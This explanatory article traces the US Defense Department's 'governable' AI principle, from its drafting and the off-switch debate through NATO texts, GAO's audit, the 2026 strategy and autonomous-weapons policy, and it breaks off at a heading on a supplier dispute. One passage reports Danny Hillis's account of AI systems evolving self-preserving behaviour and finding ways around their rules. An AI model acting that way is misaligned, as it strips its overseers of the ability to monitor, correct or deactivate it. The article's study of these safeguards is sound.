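# "Governable" AI: the US Defense Department's Principle on Detecting Failures and Switching Systems Off

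## What the principle says and how its wording was settled

"Governable" is the last of five ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the US Defense Department adopted on 24 February 2020. (The Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The Department's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, commits it to building AI capabilities that do their intended job and have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". It also promises "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which roughly means taking them off a task or turning them off. All five principles apply both in and outside combat, so they cover maintenance software as well as weapons.

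The other four are:

- **Responsible:** personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay answerable for how the Department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- **Equitable:** the Department works to keep unintended bias to a minimum.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data, methods and documentation.
- **Reliable:** every capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses for as long as it is in service.

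Much of the worry behind these principles comes from machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a program that recognizes trucks, engineers supply many thousands of photographs labeled "truck" or "not a truck", and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like, so it is hard to foresee what the program will do with a picture unlike the ones it learned from. The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* gives the example of image classifiers, which can confuse a turtle with a rifle, a mistake no small child would make. Some systems also keep learning after they enter service, so their earlier test results may no longer hold.

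### The Board's study

In July 2018, the Defense Department's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board for a set of AI ethics principles, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). The board, then chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is an advisory committee of technologists and scholars from outside the Department. The timing had much to do with Google, where about 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. Google had announced that it would not renew the contract. Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019) argued that the Department needed Silicon Valley's engineers, feared more such resistance and wanted to show that it took ethics seriously. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Department's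 Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, more or less conceded this in 2020, when he told PBS that the new principles were helping to win back support in the technology industry.

The study took 15 months. Between January and April 2019, the Board held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and public hearings at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It canceled the Harvard hearing because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legal notice for such meetings. The study drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. Participants included Turing Award winners, retired four-star generals and an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Some of them thought no military use of AI could be ethical, board member Michael McQuade, vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon, recalled in CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for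 DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then scrutinized the draft, and the Board tested it in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise. During the study, the Board cut a list of 25 candidate principles to five, Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check* reported.

One outside submission directly addressed the fifth principle. The Arms Control Association, for which Klare also attended the consultations, asked that autonomous systems deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators, but the text includes no such rule.

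### The "off switch" debate

The draft that went to the Board's public meeting, printed in FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*, said AI systems should be able to detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption" and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". Read literally, this means the AI systems themselves would do the switching off, and the draft did not mention a human operator doing it. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) took the draft as a call for machines that can diagnose their own faults, and judged this to be beyond the AI of the time.

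The meeting was held at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, with five of the twelve participating members joining by telephone. One of the callers, Danny Hillis, a computer theorist and co-founder of the company Applied Invention, thought the draft lacked something essential. According to Defense Daily (2019), he wanted it to state explicitly that a human can reliably deactivate any of the Department's AI systems if necessary. His fear came from building such systems. He told the meeting that they evolve behavior the designer can hardly predict, some of it "kind of self-preserving", and that he had watched them find "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". Such a system may also find ways around an automatic safeguard built into it, which would explain why Hillis insisted that a human be able to switch it off.

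The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that seven members discussed the off-switch question and that technical difficulties complicated the discussion. As a compromise, Schmidt proposed adding words that would allow either a human or an automatic system to do the deactivating. The members agreed and passed the amended principles unanimously. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*, written the same day, gives the amendment only as "human disengagement", but the Board's published text reads "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

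The members who spoke to reporters afterwards seemed to think they had conceded little. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, told Breaking Defense that the original wording had already allowed for a human to step in, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Medin was more interested in automatic safeguards, which need not involve AI. Ordinary software with fixed rules could monitor the less predictable program, or hardware could make certain actions physically impossible. McQuade said the point of the principle was to notice when a system does what nobody intended and then to stop it. He told Defense Daily that whether a machine or a person does the stopping was "probably not as relevant".

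A human "in the loop" approves each action before the system takes it, and can stop a bad one by withholding approval. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that acts by itself, and to stop a bad action needs both a working switch and enough warning to use it. In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board acknowledged that scale, time and cost mean humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time, and that some systems may run with little supervision. Schmidt nonetheless told the meeting that there was a line not to cross, and described it as "this notion of a human in the loop", apparently meaning human control in general. Systems that act faster than any supervisor can follow would depend on the automated half of his compromise.

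### Three wordings compared

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper could accept, change or ignore the proposal. Four months later he accepted it with changes. The table compares the draft, the Board's final text and the version the Department adopted.

| | Draft, October 2019 | Board's final text, 31 October 2019 | Department's text, 24 February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the duty | AI systems "should be designed and engineered" | the same | the Department "will design and engineer" |
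| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | the same | "unintended consequences" |
| How to stop a system | "disengage or deactivate" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" |
| What triggers the stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | the same | "unintended behavior" |

The first change strengthens the text. The Board could only advise, so it wrote "should" and didn't specify who would design the systems. The Department changed "should" to "will" and named itself as the designer.

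"Consequences" is a broader word than "harm or disruption". A footnote in the Board's supporting document had already extended "harm" beyond injury to people to include damage to the Department's own infrastructure and communications, and to its ability to conduct operations or make decisions. "Consequences" covers all of that and harmless side effects too. This makes the standard more demanding on paper, but also vaguer, because every complex machine has some effects that its designers did not plan, and the Department's sentence does not indicate which ones matter.

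Dropping "escalatory" does not narrow the rule, because "or other behavior" already covered everything else. But it removes mention of the one danger the Board had singled out, so a program manager who reads only the 2020 text will not learn that the drafters were concerned about escalation. The supporting document describes how AI systems on opposing sides could react to each other so quickly that leaders have no time to find a way out, possibly leading to a "flash war" that nobody chose. Klare explained that arms controllers cared more about this principle than the other four because it affects whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, above all a nuclear one.

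The deletion of "human or automated" drew the most notice. Navy Times listed it among the changes that could be contentious, because it undid the compromise of the October meeting. Logically, the deletion changes little. A system with an automatic cut-off and no button for a person would have satisfied the Board's wording too, so Hillis never obtained the guarantee he had asked for. The Board had also stopped short of requiring that every AI system can be shut down completely, partly because the Department already uses weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point. But the deletion removed the principle's only mention of a human being, so the wording, like that of the draft, does not specify who or what does the stopping.

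Shanahan said that lawyers had made most of the changes to fit the language to the Department, and that "the spirit and intent" of the Board's advice had survived. He also noted, correctly, that the Department had broadened "traceable" to cover all relevant personnel, where the Board had mentioned only technical experts. But the Department narrowed the first principle. The Board wanted humans to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, and the Department left outcomes out. These changes do not prove that the lawyers meant to weaken anything. PBS quoted Shanahan's explanation of "governable", which was that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that does not behave as intended.

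He defended the general looseness of the principles as deliberate, arguing that technology changes and specific restrictions would go out of date while soldiers were still bound by them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare and took part in the Board's consultations, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She objected that the word "appropriate" in the first principle leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The fifth principle doesn't use "appropriate", but "unintended" leaves comparable room because someone has to decide what was intended.

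### How NATO and the Political Declaration borrowed the language

By November 2020, NATO (2020) was describing governability in nearly the same terms as the Department, as the technical ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems. The principle in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy is looser. It commits members to AI applications that allow for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when those systems show unintended behavior. Because disengagement and deactivation are only examples, an ally could comply in another way, for instance by restricting a system to fewer functions or handing its task back to a crew. Unlike the American text, NATO's also requires "appropriate human-machine interaction", which brings people back into the principle but does not specifically put them in charge of switching systems off.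 A later revision of the strategy restated the six principles of 2021, including governability.

A second text derived from the principle was loosened in the same way within nine months. The United States launched a declaration on military AI, a set of guidelines without legal force, in The Hague in February 2023. The first version, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced, kept the Department's wording. It said states should build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" and adopt other safeguards against serious failures. In the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, from November, measure J asks for "appropriate safeguards" against failures. It gives two examples, which are the ability to detect and avoid unintended effects and the ability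 to respond when a system misbehaves, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it. Because switching a system off is now only an example, a state could endorse the measure and decide that a different safeguard is appropriate for a given system.

That same month, two US defense officials, Steene and Jenks (2023), defended this flexibility in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. They explained that the measure covers every military use of AI, including finance and recruiting, and that the safeguard should match the damage a failure could do. That is a fair reason not to require the same emergency stop for a payroll program as for a missile, but it does not explain why the requirement was dropped for missiles too. They also quote an official description of the Declaration that is firmer than measure J, under which high-consequence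 applications should be "capable of being deactivated". Their example of a good safeguard is an AI-enabled monitor that space-launch vehicles can carry, which automatically destroys the rocket when it goes wrong and reacts much faster than a person watching a screen.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023. Vergun later put the number at 47 in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

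## What detecting and disengaging require of a system

The Department's sentence on governable AI sets two duties, to detect trouble and to stop it. It leaves open who does the detecting and whose intentions count, and an engineer cannot build or test for either duty until someone settles both questions.

### Reading the clauses

Read literally, the principle requires the "AI capabilities" themselves to detect unintended consequences, so the software would have to catch its own mistakes. This is hard for a program that mistakes a turtle for a rifle, because it can check its answer only against the same faulty training. In military usage, though, a "capability" often includes the crew, their training and their procedures as well as the equipment. On that reading, a sergeant watching a screen satisfies the principle. Both readings seem defensible, but they require different things from a program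 manager. Relying on the sergeant requires a display that shows the problem and enough time to react, while relying on the machine requires a separate monitor and evidence that it works.

"Unintended" is harder to define. Suppose engineers write a program to schedule truck repairs, and a commander uses its list of worn-out trucks to decide which units are fit for battle. The designers never intended that use, the commander did, and the mechanics who enter the data may know nothing about it. The "reliable" principle helps a little because it requires every capability to have explicit, well-defined uses, which give everyone a written record to compare against. But a specification written years earlier cannot include what a commander wants on a given day. A drone can meet its specification and still cross a river that the commander ordered it to stay behind. The most workable reading is probably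 that behavior is unintended when it departs from either the documented uses or a lawful order, but the principle doesn't require that reading. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged the five principles insufficient as a guide to practice and counted standard definitions among the foundational tasks that remained.

The principle requires systems to detect unintended consequences, but it requires an off switch only for unintended behavior. Suppose a program told to find the fastest supply route picks the same road every morning, and the enemy notices and ambushes a convoy. Nobody intended the ambush, so the program should have had some means of detecting and avoiding it. But the program behaved as its designers asked, so on a strict reading the duty to provide an off switch never applies. A monitor that compares the program with its specification would report nothing wrong.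 Catching the problem would require monitoring convoy losses, which show up late and have many possible causes. The commander can still stop using the program, but engineers who build only what the text demands need not make that quick or easy.

Accidents without a faulty part predate machine learning. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* cites Three Mile Island and the Challenger disaster, in which organizational and technical causes combined, and the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. A monitor on one piece of software may detect nothing unusual when the error arises from interactions among the equipment, the crew and the chain of command.

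The off-switch duty covers only "deployed" systems, which leaves out prototypes still in the laboratory. It also applies only after a system "demonstrates" unintended behavior, so the first bad action may already have happened. The principle requires earlier action only through the word "avoid".

### The Board's engineering advice

The Defense Innovation Board assumed that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It therefore advised engineers to list the possible failures in advance, with the kind and scale of harm each could do, and to share the list with users. Its examples include attacks by an adversary, influences that nobody modeled, systems that modify themselves, and failures that arise when people and machines work together. Engineers can then ask, for each failure on the list, what sign would reveal it and what the system should do about it.

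A system should also detect when it has left its domain of use, the tasks and conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. Some departures are easy to detect. If a program was trained to recognize vehicles in daylight photographs of desert, checking the clock and the location will show that it is now operating in snow at dusk. Departures are harder to detect when the images pass these checks but differ from the training pictures in a way nobody thought to measure, such as a new camouflage pattern. An image classifier will usually still assign such an image one of the labels it learned, and may do so with a high confidence score.

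In its discussion of traceability, the Defense Innovation Board suggested, as one partial remedy, automatically probing a working system with hypothetical cases and watching for bias, brittleness or drift in the answers. It conceded that some prediction systems have no known correct answer to compare with, and thought that testing every interaction among several linked AI systems might be impossible.

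The Board advised that a system that detects it is in a situation it can't handle should ask a human operator for guidance or halt, depending on the case. Engineers should also isolate the parts of a large system so that one failing part does not bring down the rest, and let the system fail gracefully, as a drone does when it loses its image recognition but can still fly home. The Board also wanted learning systems to be interruptible without spoiling what they learn.

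For systems that could escalate a conflict, the Board borrowed an idea from stock exchanges, where "circuit breakers" halt trading when prices reach a preset threshold. Military versions might cap the force a system may use, disconnect AI cyber systems from one another, or require several layers of authorization. A circuit breaker needs only a measurement and a limit, so unlike a list of failures, it can work even when nobody foresaw the failure or understands it.

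The Board did not want every requirement applied to every system. In a footnote, it said the check on the domain of use is less important for mature technology in low-risk tasks. If deploying a system to its full extent could lead to unintended harm, the Board said the Department should not use it.

### How many alarms are real

Because faults are rare, even a sensitive monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones. In a hypothetical example, a monitor catches 95% of faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. If the system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are faulty, the monitor would flag about 100 sound decisions and 9 or 10 faulty ones.

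| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Sound decisions | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All decisions | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The monitor raises about 109 alarms, but only 9 or 10 of them (about 9%) indicate a real fault. An operator who investigates them may well stop taking alarms seriously before the first real one.

Catching more faults hardly improves this, because a monitor that caught all 10 would still raise 100 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, leaving about 10 false alarms alongside the 9 or 10 real ones. Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more faults. They can also add a second monitor and sound the alarm only when both detect a fault. If the second has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the pair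 catches 9 faults and raises 1 false alarm. But the mistakes may well not be independent, since two monitors that learned from the same data will tend to misjudge the same pictures.

These figures also help determine whether a system should halt by itself. If the single monitor stops the system at every alarm, it makes about 100 needless stops for 9.5 useful ones. Automatic halting is then worthwhile only if a useful stop prevents more than about ten times the harm that a needless stop causes. A payroll program easily meets this condition because a needless stop delays a clerk by only a few minutes, but a missile-defense system in the middle of an attack may not.

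### When halting helps and when it is dangerous

Automatic halts save time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor needs 2 seconds to detect a fault, the radio link adds 1 second, and the operator takes 5 seconds to understand the alarm and press the button. A vehicle moving at 100 meters a second covers 800 meters in those 8 seconds, even if it then stops on the spot. If the monitor can trigger the stop on board, without the link or the operator, the distance falls to 200 meters. Halving the link delay would save only 50 meters. A supply robot moving at 2 meters a second covers just 16 meters in the same 8 seconds, so a human with a button will often be good enough.

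Brookings observed that slowing systems down enough for people to intervene would often defeat their purpose. An automatic halt works well where harm builds up within seconds and the system is safe once stopped, as with a ground robot on a test range or a cyber tool that can disconnect from the network.

An aircraft that simply turns off will crash. A truck that stops on a road under fire puts its passengers in danger, and a ship may not survive if a false alarm shuts down its defenses during an attack. Disengaging can be safer than deactivating because an aircraft, for example, can break off its task and circle at a safe height with its engines and navigation still running. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what each system's safe state is, and that state may change during a mission.

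An enemy can also exploit an automatic halt. If drones shut down whenever they lose contact with their operators, as the Arms Control Association had asked, an enemy with a radio jammer can switch off the whole fleet. If they keep operating, jamming prevents the operator from stopping them. A fallback such as flying home reduces both risks, provided that the drone can find its way without the link and that the route home is safe.

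### From principle to program requirements

None of this happens unless somebody writes it into a program's requirements, the list of things a contractor must deliver and testers must check. The Department took a step in that direction with a memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, which the Department of Defense (2021) issued in May of that year over the signature of the deputy secretary. The memo reaffirmed the five principles with only trivial changes of wording, applied them to AI capabilities "of any scale", and set out six "tenets" for putting them into practice:

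- governance, meaning oversight and accountability both across the Department and within each of its components;
- warfighter trust, through training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback;
- tools and risk management throughout the life of an AI product, from purchase onward;
- requirements validation, which means writing responsible AI into all applicable AI requirements;
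- cooperation with allies, universities and industry;
- a workforce with the necessary skills.

The testing process covers the duty to detect through real-time monitoring, but none of the six tenets mentions disengaging or deactivating anything. A program office that worked through all six would still have to go back to the principle itself to find the duty to provide an off switch.

In 2022 the Department turned the tenets into an implementation plan with 64 lines of effort. By April 2026, 29 were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

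### The Government Accountability Office's review

The best public evidence on compliance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026) examined how the Department carries out "Responsible AI", the Department's name for its approach to implementing the 2020 principles. GAO surveyed ten components, including the military services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

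NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that in four of the ten, officials told GAO that the requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, while the other seven expected that someone would. The three officials' uncertainty is more troubling for the governable principle, because if nobody is watching, a fault that appears only in service will go unnoticed and the off switch will be of little use.

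Six officials had identified risks in operating their systems and four had not. The Board had asked engineers to list failures in advance, so the four may have more work ahead of them than the six. Listing failures is harder when the supplier keeps its model secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, an Air Force response included a complaint that industry's proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms.

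The offices meant to help are short of staff. The Department authorized ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the Department was restructuring the office above it. The council through which components share their responsible-AI problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

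Ten projects cannot show how the whole Department is doing, and GAO cautioned against generalizing from them. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought there were probably more. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answers are also the officials' own descriptions, and some projects were at an early stage, when gaps in the requirements are less worrying. Most had taken at least initial steps toward the tenets.

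The survey measured alignment with the tenets, so a project's result does not show whether it has an off switch or how well that switch works. The components answered between June and August 2025, so the figures of four and three describe the Department before its leaders issued a new AI strategy in January 2026.

The tenets were never binding in the way an order is. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they came in a memo, "so it's not a department instruction", though people who build AI for the Pentagon understood them to be important.

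### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) strategy, issued on 9 January in a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth, is mostly about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which in AI research usually means that a system does what its makers or users intend. If he meant that, he was accepting more of the unintended behavior that the governable principle is meant to catch. This need not contradict the principle. A military that fields imperfect systems quickly could compensate with better monitoring and better off switches, but the strategy does not call for them.

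Some of the strategy's orders would make these requirements harder to meet. It calls for the Department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A new model can fail in new ways, so engineers would have about a month to revise their list of failures and recheck the monitor. Hegseth also named testing and certification among the areas where the Department must remove "blockers".

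A passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" gives the phrase a different meaning from the one it had in 2021. It rejects "utopian idealism" and bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It also requires models to be free of supplier usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and contracts to include an "any lawful use" term. It does not mention monitoring, failure or switching systems off. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the document omits the ethical use of AI, and called the 2020 principles "conspicuously absent".

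There is no public sign, however, that anyone has rescinded the principles. The strategy does not name or cancel them. Nine months later, GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them, and listed leadership on the principles among the duties of the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Department of the Air Force has also kept the 2021 memo on its list of Defense Department guidance. The U.S. Department of Defense page that announced the principles now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be outdated, but this notice only marks the press release as archived and does not revoke the principles.

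The principles are nonetheless in a weaker position than before. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, which gives officials a reason to rewrite the principles or the tenets. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The principles rest on a secretary's memo rather than an act of Congress, so program managers who found the off-switch requirement inconvenient could presumably ask the board to waive it.

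## How the principle bears on autonomous weapons

A secretary's memo sets out the governable principle for most military AI. For weapons, the principle also appears in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a binding internal policy first issued in 2012. The 2023 revision quotes all five AI principles and requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them. Neither the principle nor the directive bans such weapons or requires a human to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

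### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but it is designed to let a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only a single target or particular group that an operator has selected, such as one formation of tanks. A missile sent against three tanks on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous. A missile sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if it carries the same recognition software, because a model is too broad to count as a particular group.

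| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Can an operator stop it after activation? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Not necessarily, since the category includes "fire and forget" missiles | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, by definition | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against objects |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Not necessarily | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

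Weapons of all three kinds must let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), said this does not require manual control of the weapon. A person who studies the battlefield and decides to launch has exercised judgment, and the weapon can then operate by itself.

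The directive is more specific than the principle about stopping a weapon. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The controls must also show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". Having a procedure doesn't guarantee that an order to deactivate will reach a weapon already in flight.

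The principle leaves "unintended" undefined, but the directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. For weapons, then, the intentions that count are those of the people using them, rather than the designers'. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but it gives no number for those levels.

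The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The Defense Innovation Board worried that AI cyber systems could escalate a conflict, but the Department has only the general principle to apply to them.

### Senior review and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must then verify that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon, that someone will monitor for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. They must also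 verify that the weapon is consistent with the AI principles, so a weapon that cannot be disengaged or deactivated should in theory fail the review.

The main exemption from the senior review covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Weapons that select people as targets are permissible but must pass the review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the review requirements, so the duties concerning human judgment and the AI principles still formally apply, but nobody at that level would have to check that the weapon meets them. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon when DefenseScoop asked about the reviews for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal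 autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, called the revision its first major update. According to Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits on development.

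### The case against relying on an off switch

Critics of autonomous weapons have practical reasons to doubt that an off switch will prevent a wrongful strike. Two of these reasons, slow human reactions and jammed radio links, apply to any machine that relies on a remote operator to stop it.

A third reason is that people tend to defer to machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An operator who sees a target labeled "hostile" and has a minute to decide will often accept the label. The problem also affects semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon whose software finds, tracks and prioritizes targets needs no senior review as long as a person selects the target. If that person approves whatever the software puts at the top of the list, the software in practice chooses the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence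 from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army air-defense system, is a real-world test of these objections. Its radar and computers track and classify objects in the sky. It can then wait for its crew to order a launch or, in automatic mode, fire unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published the next year, found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification equipment gave no friendly reply, and the battery was working without its full communications equipment. The crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide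 whether to fire.

Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had by then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the report appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

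Speed and deference both contributed to the first accident. The battery's poor communications, though not caused by jamming, left the crew with fewer ways to check the computer's output. An off switch would not have helped, because the crew could already have held fire and saw no reason to. Requiring human approval for every strike would not have saved the Tornado either, since humans approved that one. Extra time might have saved it, because investigators thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the battery's crew.

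The second accident had more to do with the controls. Standby was in effect an off switch, and it worked until somebody took the system out of standby without realizing what it would do next. The directive addresses this kind of mistake by requiring controls to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. But it exempts tasks like defending troops against missiles from senior review, so checking the controls would fall to the ordinary acquisition process.

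In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force on the Patriot recommended more operator involvement. It noted that largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If each sortie had passed a Patriot once and the system had misclassified one in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

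The Patriot accidents also complicate a popular compromise because they happened in the air. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse a sensor, but opposes them in close combat on the ground. Ramos's own experience shows that human judgment fails too. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorized fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. The shots hit the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between those reports might have helped, provided a person still made the decision.

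### Limits that work without an operator

Defenders of the American approach can reply that the off switch was meant to be one of several safeguards. The directive's limits on time and area still work when the operator is slow or the link is jammed. Suppose a drone flies at 30 meters a second and loses contact with its operator. If it can keep searching for targets for 10 minutes, it could strike anywhere within 18 kilometers, an area of about 1,000 square kilometers. A 2-minute limit reduces the range to 3.6 kilometers and the area to about 41 square kilometers, a twenty-fifth of the original.

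Automatic termination can enforce such limits. A weapon can detect that its time has run out far more easily than that it has misidentified a bus. A clock is hard to jam, though an enemy may be able to feed false signals to the navigation system that keeps the weapon inside its area. These limits reduce how much harm a mistaken weapon can do, but not how often it makes mistakes inside the permitted area. They would not have helped the Tornado, which was flying through the airspace the Patriot was defending.

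The Defense Innovation Board also replied, in footnote 85 of its supporting document, that some existing weapons cannot be recalled once launched and that holding AI to a higher standard could constrain the Department. This is persuasive for a missile that uses AI to steer toward a ship that an officer has picked. Many older missiles cannot be recalled either, and better guidance may keep the missile from hitting the ship next to the target. The argument is less persuasive for a weapon that picks its target after launch, because the officer who launches it has not decided what it should hit and may learn that it has chosen wrongly only when it is too late to intervene. A higher standard for such weapons would compensate for the lack of a human decision about the target.

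### Human control or human judgment

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. "Control" suggests that a person can still influence the weapon after launch, while the American term, "judgment", allows the person's role to end at launch. But the campaigners' phrase is not much more precise, because "meaningful" needs interpretation just as the American "appropriate" does. A government could claim that setting a time limit before launch gives it meaningful control.

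The International Committee of the Red Cross was more concrete in its 2021 position. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation". Much of what it proposed for these other weapons resembles Directive 3000.09. The larger disagreements are over weapons that target people, which the directive permits after review, and over legal force. The Department can rewrite its own directive, and the president has ordered it to do so. The Red Cross wants international law, which would bind a country even if its defense secretary wanted a different policy.

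### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, a supplier's terms could restrict military uses that the Department's own rules allowed. The January 2026 strategy aimed to end this by requiring contracts to permit "any lawful use". Since American policy permits autonomous weapons, a company bound by this term cannot object merely because its model is used in one.

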